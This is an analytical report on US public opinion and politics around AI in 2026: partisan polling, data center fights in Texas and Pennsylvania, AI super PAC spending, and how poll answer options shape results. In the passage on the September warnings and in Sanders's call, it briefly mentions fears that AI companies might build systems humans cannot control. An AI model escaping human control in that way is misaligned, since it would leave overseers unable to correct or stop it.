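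The gap between the parties also depends on who is counted as an independent. When Annenberg republished the spring results in August, it assigned people to parties somewhat differently and counted 162 independents instead of 115. The party gap on AI's impact fell from 12 points to 7, although nobody's answers had changed. In the summer survey, the gap was 5 points (41% to 36%). The margin of error on these gaps is about 7 points after weighting, so the parties may hardly have differed by this measure.

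Democrats and Republicans differed more in September 2026 on the speed of AI's development. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 6 points. Nationally, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the 63% who had told Pew in February that it was advancing too quickly.

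The table gives the percentage in each party who chose the more negative answer. The questions differ between rows, so the two parties can be compared within a row, but the rows do not form a continuous trend.

| Date | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 50 | 51 | +1 |
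| February–March 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 35 | 47 | +12 |
| February 27–March 3, 2026 | Negative view of AI | 33 | 56 | +23 |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 50 | about 75 | about +25 |

Opinions of AI companies also split by party. In May, Axios (2026) reported results from the annual corporate reputation survey it runs with the Harris Poll. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2026, up from one point in 2024. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X had also widened. Partisan gaps as large as OpenAI's are unusual for a well-regarded brand. The average gap among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, down from 2.55 a year earlier, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

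### Whether Republicans are following Trump

One explanation for the reversal is that Republicans warmed to AI because Trump championed it. Axios suggested that his embrace of AI might be reassuring some people in his party. In a February 2026 interview with NBC, he dismissed fears about AI's effect on jobs, saying that people had once made the same predictions about the internet and robots.

The best evidence for this view is how quickly each party's confidence in the government changed. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, which probably contributed to this reversal. But the question is partly about the government itself, and people usually trust it more when their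 own party runs it, whatever they think of AI.

Anthropic angered the Trump administration in early 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation score differed by only one point between the parties, while Republicans clearly preferred OpenAI and other AI companies. This is consistent with Republicans taking their view of a company partly from Trump, though many people who rated Anthropic may have known little about it. In Pew's February survey, just 6% of adults said they used its chatbot, Claude.

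Fox's April poll points mildly in the same direction. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, 57% viewed AI favorably, four points more than among all Republicans. The gap between MAGA supporters and other Republicans was larger, because MAGA supporters made up most of the Republican total. If their share was about five in seven, as NBC's figures suggest, around 43% of other Republicans viewed AI favorably, some 14 points fewer than among MAGA supporters. The groups are small, so the true difference could be anything from negligible to very large.

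On policy, however, many Republicans did not share Trump's position or did not know it. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. Asked what they cared about most in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. However, 42% thought Trump prioritized innovation, while 28% thought he prioritized safety.

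Republicans also continued to support regulation. In October, 61% wanted more of it, compared with 59% the previous December, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while Trump's administration was trying to get more built.

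If Trump's support made Republicans like AI more, it did not persuade most of them to leave it unregulated or to accept a data center nearby. In the NBC poll, Republicans were evenly divided in their views of AI, and seemed favorable mainly in comparison with Democrats.

The opposite signal may have mattered as much for Democrats, since a voter who disliked Trump could easily come to see AI as a cause he shared with the executives around him. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reported in January on a poll, produced partly by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, in which a majority of registered voters were concerned about the president's close relationships with technology companies.

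The party gap on AI was much larger when a survey question named politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats, but only 8% of Republicans, thought Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. That gap was 65 points, compared with 12 on AI's likely impact. It was still the smallest gap on the eight issues on which the survey compared Harris with Trump. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points.

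Axios also suggested that, apart from Trump, the gap between the parties may reflect age, since younger voters lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. But age can explain only a little of the 36-point gap between the parties' net ratings in NBC's poll. Voters under 35 had a net rating of −44, so older voters must have averaged about −12. If the share of voters under 35 were ten points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, that would add only about 3 points to the gap.

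Age may matter more to the trend than party. McClain and Park found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Some of the change in each party may therefore reflect a change between generations. Partisanship could also explain some of the change by age, if young people have soured on AI because most of them dislike Trump.

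Worries about work could also contribute to the gap between the parties. Half of employed Democrats told Annenberg they were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Differences in AI use probably do not explain the gap, since about a third of each party were heavy users in the summer.

Republicans' opinion of AI rose sharply in the fall of 2026, just after Trump promoted AI at a White House event. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported in September that AI's favorability among Americans had dropped sharply since December. Republicans' net rating was −1 that month. Trump then held a summit with technology companies, argued that they should "self-regulate", and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". In early October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research,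 2026) put Republicans' net rating at +15.

That 16-point rise only brought Republicans back to about where they had been in December, when their net rating was +17. September was the unusual month, when AI executives were themselves calling for a slowdown and warning of the dangers. The rise looks like a response to Trump, but Republicans may simply have recovered from a run of bad news. Part of it may also be chance. If each poll included about 420 Republicans, the margin of error on the change would be 13 points by the simple formula, and nearly 18 if weighting widened it as much as it did for the AP-NORC Center's group of 405.

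Other voters also seem to have become more favorable toward AI over the same period. The national net rating rose 10 points, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were about 42% of the sample, their rise accounts for just under 7 of those points, so the net rating among Democrats and independents must have risen by about 6 points on average. Few of them were likely following Trump's lead, and 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the renaming order.

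## How both parties campaigned on AI from March to November 2026

Neither party campaigned on a unified AI position in 2026. President Trump wanted AI companies to move fast with little regulation, while many Republican candidates promised to restrict the data centers those companies needed. Democrats generally wanted more regulation but never agreed on a plan, and their most specific promises were also about data centers.

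### Competing plans in Congress

In early June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of a national AI law that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said it would address AI's dangers "without smothering American innovation". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft the same day, saying it did not meet "the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, a national federation of labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the provision overriding state laws.

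House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, also wanted preemption but expected the bill to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than from Obernolte. He said he was against "any form of preventing innovation in America" and thought federal law should override "bad local policies". He did not say which policies were bad or how long the override should last.

Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in the major AI companies through a public fund. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt the public, and the fund could eventually pay dividends to citizens or help finance Medicare and education. Sanders argued that the public should own a share of the companies because they had built their products from the public's writing, art and social media posts.

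Trump was also interested in public ownership. On June 5 he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". He seems to have wanted the public to share in the profits, while Sanders also wanted control over what the companies did. But a voter who read only the headlines could have thought the two men agreed.

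House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up the party's AI commission in December 2025 to write a plan for Congress. One of its leaders, Ted Lieu of California, said in June that it would have a framework by the end of the year, ready "for when Democrats are in control next year". The timetable was reasonable for a party that could not yet pass a bill, but it meant that Democratic candidates might face voters in November without a national plan.

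### Why data centers became the local form of the issue

Few voters had any say over how companies developed AI models, but data centers need land, electricity, water and permits, and state and local officials control many of these. In *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026), the political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus said that data centers "connect economic development to everyday concerns" such as electricity bills, water supplies and property rights.

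A large data center may require new power lines and power plants, and households pay for part of them if the utility recovers the cost from all its customers. Democratic senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker backed a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. Data centers also brought few permanent jobs, and people in rural areas worried about wells and farmland. Several Texas counties sued to stop construction.

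By August, the Texas grid operator was tracking requests from proposed data centers for more than 400 gigawatts, roughly enough to power the US South, according to Kearney and Crooks. Developers often request more power than they end up using, but residents could not know which projects would go ahead.

Data centers also became a target for people whose real complaint was about AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported on a post-election discussion in which the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said his focus group participants had called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Telling participants that data centers support GPS and Netflix persuaded few of them, since those services already worked. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought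 voters were angrier about losing control over a fast-changing world than about any particular use of AI.

Data centers had also brought large investments to Texas, and Mamo himself opposed a national ban because some places wanted the economic development. But in a Gallup survey in March, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year.

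Candidates of both parties called for limits on new data centers. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a one-year moratorium. Among Democrats running for governor, Amy Acton of Ohio wanted a "conditional moratorium" and Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia campaigned for a statewide pause. In July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. *Governors' Races Are Being Increasingly Buffeted by the Toxic Politics* (Levy, 2026) reported in August that more governors were changing their positions or putting more pressure on data centers.

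Democrats considering a run for president in 2028 were more cautious. On August 10, Sanders called on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 potential candidates whether they agreed. None endorsed the demand, and about half, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, did not reply. Only Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed support for even a data center pause.

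Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, objected most directly, asking, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He argued that the time would be useful only if the country used it to plan for its energy needs. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson thought the caution was a mistake and that Vice President Vance could get ahead of the Democrats by backing a moratorium first. The hopefuls did face a harder question than candidates for governor, because a governor can stop issuing permits, but stopping AI development would require a policy that covered the whole industry, and probably China as well.

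### The Texas governor's race

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had spent a decade attracting data centers. In 2015 he signed a law exempting large ones from sales tax for 20 years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). In November 2025, at an event for a $40 billion Google investment, he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development".

He changed course the next summer as rural communities began to object. On June 30 he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the centers' tax break. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's grid and ordered an audit of their power use, water use and tax incentives. On September 21 he directed the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for data center projects until reviews of their effects were complete.

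His Democratic opponent, state representative Gina Hinojosa, had made data centers a central part of her campaign. She wanted a moratorium until the legislature, due to meet in January, could pass permanent protections, according to Foxhall (2026) in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. Her proposed laws would end subsidies, require union labor, ban nondisclosure agreements and make developers show that households would not pay more for power or water. In one campaign video she burned a copy of the 2015 tax break law.

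By September both candidates wanted restrictions, and in a University of Houston poll in October, 79% of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers. The candidates argued largely about whether voters could believe Abbott. His press secretary told ABC News that the governor had "the strongest data center guardrails in the country" (*Texas Democrats see data centers as a winning issue*, 2026). Hinojosa called a temporary moratorium "a scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift his the day after the election. She argued that only permanent laws would protect Texans.

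She had some evidence on her side. In October, two advocacy groups found that the environmental agency's automated system had approved some construction permits despite Abbott's order. The agency suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications. Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called Abbott's promises "smoke and mirrors" and said he would not vote for him. (Miller had just lost his primary to a candidate Abbott supported, so he was hardly a neutral critic.)

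Hinojosa also told ABC News that data centers were a "physical manifestation" of a governor doing what wealthy interests wanted. This wider argument gave people who did not live near a data center a reason to care about the issue. One lifelong Republican with a data center planned near his family's farm told ABC News that he would vote for a Democrat for the first time. ABC still rated the race as leaning Republican, and no Democrat had won the governorship since 1990.

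Hinojosa won. On November 13, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. Hinojosa's prediction was off by nine days. Abbott's reason had some basis, since 433 of the 465 projects had answered the grid operator's questions, but the operator was not due to publish its findings until December 10. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to supply a SpaceX data center.

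### The Pennsylvania governor's race

Josh Shapiro, who had welcomed Amazon's project in 2025, faced similar pressure in Pennsylvania. Developers had proposed more than 120 data centers there, among the most of any state, according to The Express' *Data centers are ‘redefining’ midterm races across Pennsylvania* (2026). By July, both Shapiro and his Republican opponent, state treasurer Stacy Garrity, had become less enthusiastic about data centers, Huangpu (2026) reported in *Where Shapiro and Garrity stand on Pennsylvania data centers*. In August, Shapiro's administration condemned "irresponsible" data centers, and Garrity supported a "pause".

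The parties' roles on this issue were nearly the reverse of those in Texas. The Republican challenger called for a pause, and the Democratic governor defended his record. The candidates discussed data centers in their October debate, which CBS News covered in *What did Shapiro-Garrity debate reveal about Pennsylvania's gubernatorial race?* (2026). Shapiro's reversal was still drawing scrutiny two days before the election, partly because he might run for president, according to Inside Climate News' *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (2026).

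Candidates further down the ballot fought over data centers more bitterly. They took positions on the issue in at least 20 competitive state legislative races, according to Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026). In a suburban state senate race, an ad accused Democrat Chris Thomas of being "bankrolled" by "data center insiders", citing his paid work for an engineering firm that had advised on an Amazon project. His campaign manager said Thomas did only temporary work there, years after the firm consulted on the project.

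In the same race, a progressive group attacked the Republican incumbent, Tracy Pennycuick, for supporting faster permits for data centers. Near Scranton, where developers had proposed dozens of data centers in one senate district, Democrat Brian Wrightson campaigned mainly on opposing them.

Shapiro won a second term, while Abbott lost after making much the same change. These results are weak evidence on whether changing position helps, because the races differed in too many other ways. Shapiro was a popular Democrat in a strong year for Democrats. His opponent had herself only recently become less supportive of data centers, so she was less able than Hinojosa to present the governor's change of position as insincere.

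### The September warnings and Trump's reply

In September, as warnings about AI increased, the national debate turned to whether it was too dangerous. Many leaders in the field, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Their argument was harder to dismiss because some of them ran the companies building AI. Supporters of a slowdown argued that these companies might soon build systems they could not control, and that it would then be too late to write the rules.

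Trump rejected it, attacked so-called doomers online, and took what Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called an "all-gas, no-brakes" approach to AI. The case for this approach was the same one his allies had made for preemption, that heavy regulation would help China catch up. If AI will bring great wealth and military power to the country that leads in it, a country that slows down alone gives up those benefits without making the technology safer elsewhere.

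At his autumn summit with technology companies, Trump argued that they should "self-regulate". That position had some public support, since the tech industry had tied with the states and Congress in a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI. But most voters in the poll also wanted careful development, and self-regulation gave them no assurance that companies would be careful.

Rothschild said other Republicans had more nuanced views, pointing to an August memo on data centers from within the party. Some broke with Trump more openly. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was among the loudest supporters of state AI regulation, which Trump had spent a year trying to override. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described how the backlash had put Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, on the same side as Sanders.

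The Republicans who called for data center pauses disagreed with Trump about construction, but not necessarily about AI. A candidate could oppose a data center in Michigan and still want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible, although these positions would conflict if enough states blocked data centers.

On September 18, the Associated Press reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) that potential Democratic presidential candidates were hurrying to respond to the warnings. Jeffries said on television that the House commission was proof the party was acting, and promised "an aggressive framework". Rothschild judged that Democrats stressed the urgency of the problem but were "all over the map" on what to do about it.

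### Democrats' message in October

By the end of October, Democrats were talking about technology much more. In *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, Mills and Curi (2026) reported on a study of 21 potential presidential candidates, whose mentions of technology had nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases since January. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases.

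Those figures cover technology in general, including phone bans in schools, so they overstate the attention to AI. The study also came from Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for technology regulation and whose US director said Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on AI. Still, the proposals had become more concrete. House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the market crashed, and others in the party proposed rules on transparency and "kill switches" for AI models.

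Democrats also attacked Republicans over preemption. Five days before the election, Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together was starting a $4 million ad campaign in four competitive House districts. The ads attacked Republicans Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan for voting in May 2025 to block state AI laws.

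The ads were accurate about what the four had voted for but somewhat misleading about their reasons, because that vote was on Trump's entire tax and spending bill. Tomorrow Together chose the subject because voters it polled in those districts were more worried about blocking state AI laws than about data centers. Democrats in Congress had also been united on preemption in 2025.

Democrats still had no common plan on AI after winning. On November 13, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that a Democratic group was starting to look for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028.

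### The AI super PACs

Much of the AI industry's political money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), the network wanted light regulation and one national set of AI rules to replace state laws.

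A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections. Both networks had separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. Voters who disliked AI companies could therefore find industry money on both sides of the argument over regulation.

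Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. The method is to raise a very large sum, spend some of it against a few opponents and reward allies in both parties. If it works, other politicians avoid the subject and the group never has to spend the rest.

The main test was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Hochul signed in December 2025. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count from federal filings is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two networks together. By either count, the race accounted for more than 40% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

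Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had made an example of Bores and defeated him, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much and also lost. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation.

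Leading the Future spent much less on the general election, about $10 million, and put most of it into safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

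The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The $4.8 million is more than 5% of AI super PACs' total midterm spending, so either much of it came after Sledge's count or he did not consider the race contested.

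AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch. That was about 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending listed in PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses federal filings through November 13. Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, spent about $224 million on Texas politics alone, most of it supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate.

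*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their money into victories. Their losses may have had more to do with the party of the candidates they backed than with AI. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, as Stan noted, citing a count by Fortune. Republicans with other backers also did badly. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent $345 million, only 3% of it toward winning outcomes, while its Democratic counterpart's candidates won every race that had been called.

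A count of wins also leaves out any influence the money had on what candidates were willing to say. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Jeffries' five-member commission included Democrats who had received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. That support evidently did not secure agreement on everything, since in June the commission had rejected a bill that included a version of the preemption Leading the Future wanted.

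Battleground candidates may have been easier to influence. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a September Politico report that strategists in three of the most competitive House races were advising Democrats not to discuss AI regulation, because they feared that technology groups would spend heavily against anyone who did. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October and used little of it in contested races, so those candidates may have stayed quiet to avoid attacks that would not have come.

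## What later polls found about trust in the parties on AI

In a national poll in April 2026, 97% of voters named a party that would handle AI better. In another poll a week later, only 37% of adults did, and 51% trusted neither party. Most of the difference came from the answers the pollsters allowed, since opinion cannot have moved that far in a week. Differences in the allowed answers also complicate nearly every comparison between the March NBC News poll and later polls. NBC appears not to have repeated its question before the election.

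### Two polls in April

*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported the higher figure. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from April 17 to 20, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. So few declined to choose that the question must have been a forced choice, or close to one. The poll's topline (Fox News, 2026) prints "don't know" in parentheses, which usually means respondents had to volunteer that answer. Three-quarters of the voters also spoke to a live interviewer by phone, where rejecting both options takes more effort than picking one.

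The Democrats' 5-point lead was within its margin of error of about 6 points. The formula used for the NBC poll gives 1.96 × √((0.97 − 0.0025) ÷ 1,001) = 0.061.

Many of these voters probably named the party they preferred overall. In the same poll, 52% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House district and 47% for the Republican, also a 5-point lead. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party on AI and 13% chose the Democrats. Independents split 54% to 46%, so almost none declined to choose. Yet when Fox asked everyone to name the country's most important issue in their own words, the results had no category for AI, though they had one for gun control, which less than half a percent named.

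The other April poll, conducted by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, surveyed 2,560 adults online from April 24 to 28 and asked about half of them the AI question. Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) reported that 19% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 18% the Republicans, 11% both equally and 51% neither. Respondents saw all four answers on the screen, so "neither" was as easy to choose as a party.

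In this poll, 37% of people named a party, almost the same as the 39% in NBC's. But 51% answered "neither", compared with 33% in March, and the share who rated the parties equally was less than half as large. Ipsos also recorded more "neither" answers than NBC on the economy, immigration, crime and health care, by between 9 and 15 points. The 18-point difference on AI is only slightly larger, which suggests that trust did not collapse in the eight weeks between the polls.

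Some of that difference may arise because about 20% of Ipsos's sample were not registered to vote. But even if all of them had answered "neither" on AI, about 39% of registered voters would still have given that answer ((51 − 20) ÷ 0.80). The rest of the difference probably comes from the format, because NBC's "neither" option was less prominent than an answer on a screen.

### Conflicting results in September

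Rothschild reported on September 15 that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll preferred Republicans to Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, which was within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 to 10 points on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit. Hurley and Schmidt (2026), in *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink*, attributed Democrats' strength in that poll largely to frustration with Trump's handling of the economy.

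Republicans led on AI by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women. They led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Young people also had the worst opinion of AI in NBC's poll, but they lean Democratic anyway, so it is unclear how much AI added to that gap.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, showed the Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29% among registered voters. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties, and 16% gave no opinion.

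The shift from R+2 to D+13 is 15 points. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 voters, the margin of error on that shift would be about 8 points, or 10 with a design effect like the one in Marist's October survey, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The two polls still disagree when AI is compared with the other issues in each poll, which should cancel out any general lean a pollster has. AI was the Democrats' worst issue in the New York Times/Siena poll, but in Quinnipiac's poll it tied with the cost of living as their second-best of seven, behind health care.

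Voters may really have moved toward the Democrats in those two weeks, when Trump was attacking the people who warned about AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives this some support. Rasmussen surveyed 1,074 likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20 and described the Democrats' advantage on AI as significant, though only subscribers can see the party figures. It also found that 64% thought the government needed to regulate AI, while 26% preferred to leave it to the free market.

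An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 found no such lead. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the Democrats and the Republicans. Those rounded figures are consistent with a lead of a few points, but not with one of 13 points.

The October polls fell in between. From October 1 to 5, Navigator Research found that 32% of Americans trusted the Democrats on AI, 23% trusted "Trump and Republicans", and 44% trusted neither or were unsure. Naming Trump may have put off some people who would otherwise have chosen the Republicans, or attracted some who prefer him to his party. From October 9 to 13, Ipsos repeated its April question, again with about 1,270 adults. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) reported that 26% trusted the Democrats, 19% the Republicans, 6% both equally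 and 49% neither.

### How the answer options shape the result

The table compares NBC's March result with six later ones. The last column shows the share of people naming a party who chose the Democrats. All figures are percentages.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers | Named a party | Democratic share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Feb. 27–Mar. 3 | Registered voters | 19 | 20 | Both about the same 24, neither good 33, not sure 4 | 39 | 49 |
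| Fox News | Apr. 17–20 | Registered voters | 51 | 46 | About 3 in all | 97 | 53 |
| Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos | Apr. 24–28 | Adults | 19 | 18 | Both equally 11, neither 51 | 37 | 51 |
| New York Times/Siena | Released Sept. 15 | Voters | 40 | 42 | 18 in all | 82 | 49 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 29 | Registered voters | 42 | 29 | No difference 13 (volunteered), no opinion 16 | 71 | 59 |
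| Navigator Research | Oct. 1–5 | Americans | 32 | 23 | Neither or unsure 44 | 55 | 58 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Oct. 9–13 | Adults | 26 | 19 | Both equally 6, neither 49 | 45 | 58 |

The share of people who named a party depended mostly on how easy it was to give another answer. It was lowest in the NBC and Ipsos polls, where people could rate the parties equally or reject both. It was higher in Quinnipiac's poll, where voters had to volunteer that they saw no difference, and highest in Fox's. The New York Times/Siena question probably offered only the two parties as well, since so few people gave other answers.

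Someone who thinks the Democrats would be slightly less bad on AI might answer "neither" to Ipsos but would probably name the Democrats to Quinnipiac. Someone with no idea which party would be better might say so to Quinnipiac but pick a party for Fox out of general loyalty. All of these answers are truthful, because a forced choice shows which party people lean toward, while a question that offers "neither" shows how many prefer not to pick one.

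The answer options matter less on issues where most people already have a preference. On the economy, 80% of voters named a party in NBC's March poll and 90% did in Quinnipiac's, a difference of 10 points. On AI the difference was 32 points. Some of that difference may reflect a real change in opinion between March and September, but opinions on AI were evidently weak enough for the wording to shift them substantially.

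In Quinnipiac's poll, 16% of voters gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. Ipsos did not list "no opinion" as an answer, and only 1% skipped the AI question, so some people without a view probably answered "neither", as some seem to have done in NBC's poll. The exact shares answering "neither" are therefore not directly comparable across polls, and the NBC and Ipsos figures do not show that distrust of both parties rose from a third of the public to half.

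But under all of these wordings, fewer people named a party on AI than on other issues. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% named one on AI, and the next-lowest share was 78%, on corruption in government. In the October Ipsos poll, which asked about 13 issues, the two lowest shares were again on AI (45%) and corruption (55%). In Navigator's poll, 44% answered "neither" or "unsure" on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

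AI stood out less in these polls than it had in March, when no other issue on NBC's list was within 33 points of it. The March gap was partly because NBC did not ask about corruption. Many people reject both parties on corruption because they think both are corrupt. In the April Ipsos poll, 44% answered "neither" on that issue, only 7 points lower than on AI.

### Whether Democrats gained

The Democratic share of people who named a party is easier to compare across polls because it excludes everyone who chose another answer. It was between 49% and 53% in the three spring polls and 58% or 59% in the three polls from late September and October, although the questions were very different. The close agreement among the later polls is partly luck, since each of these figures has a margin of error of around 4 points. The New York Times/Siena poll is the exception at 49%.

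This measure does not completely remove the effect of format, because people who name a party only when pressed may lean differently from those who name one readily. The two Ipsos polls avoid this problem because the same company asked the same question in the same way, so they are the best evidence of a change.

Between April and October, the share trusting the Democrats on AI rose from 19% to 26%. With about 1,270 people answering each time, the margin of error on that change is:

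1.96 × √((0.19 × 0.81 + 0.26 × 0.74) ÷ 1,270) = 0.032, or about 3 points.

Weighting hardly widens the margin of error, since the published margin for half the sample is 2.8 points and the simple formula gives 2.7. So the Democrats' 7-point gain was very probably real. The growth in their lead over Republicans, from 1 point to 7, is less certain because its margin of error is about 5 points and rounding could account for another point or so.

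Democrats gained on everything else too. The next table gives the results for all 11 issues that Ipsos asked about both times.

| Issue | Democrats, April to October | Republicans, April to October | Change in advantage toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 31 to 37 | 30 to 23 | 13 |
| Economy | 33 to 37 | 34 to 28 | 10 |
| Taxes | 31 to 36 | 34 to 29 | 10 |
| Cost of living | 33 to 38 | 28 to 24 | 9 |
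| Corruption in government | 26 to 32 | 26 to 23 | 9 |
| Crime | 25 to 30 | 39 to 35 | 9 |
| Iran | 34 to 37 | 32 to 26 | 9 |
| Immigration | 34 to 37 | 39 to 35 | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence | 19 to 26 | 18 to 19 | 6 |
| Education and schools | 38 to 41 | 30 to 27 | 6 |
| Health care | 42 to 44 | 25 to 21 | 6 |

Over six months, the advantage moved toward the Democrats by 6 points on AI and by an average of 8.8 points on the ten other issues. AI was one of the issues on which they gained least, so there is no sign that they won people over on AI in particular.

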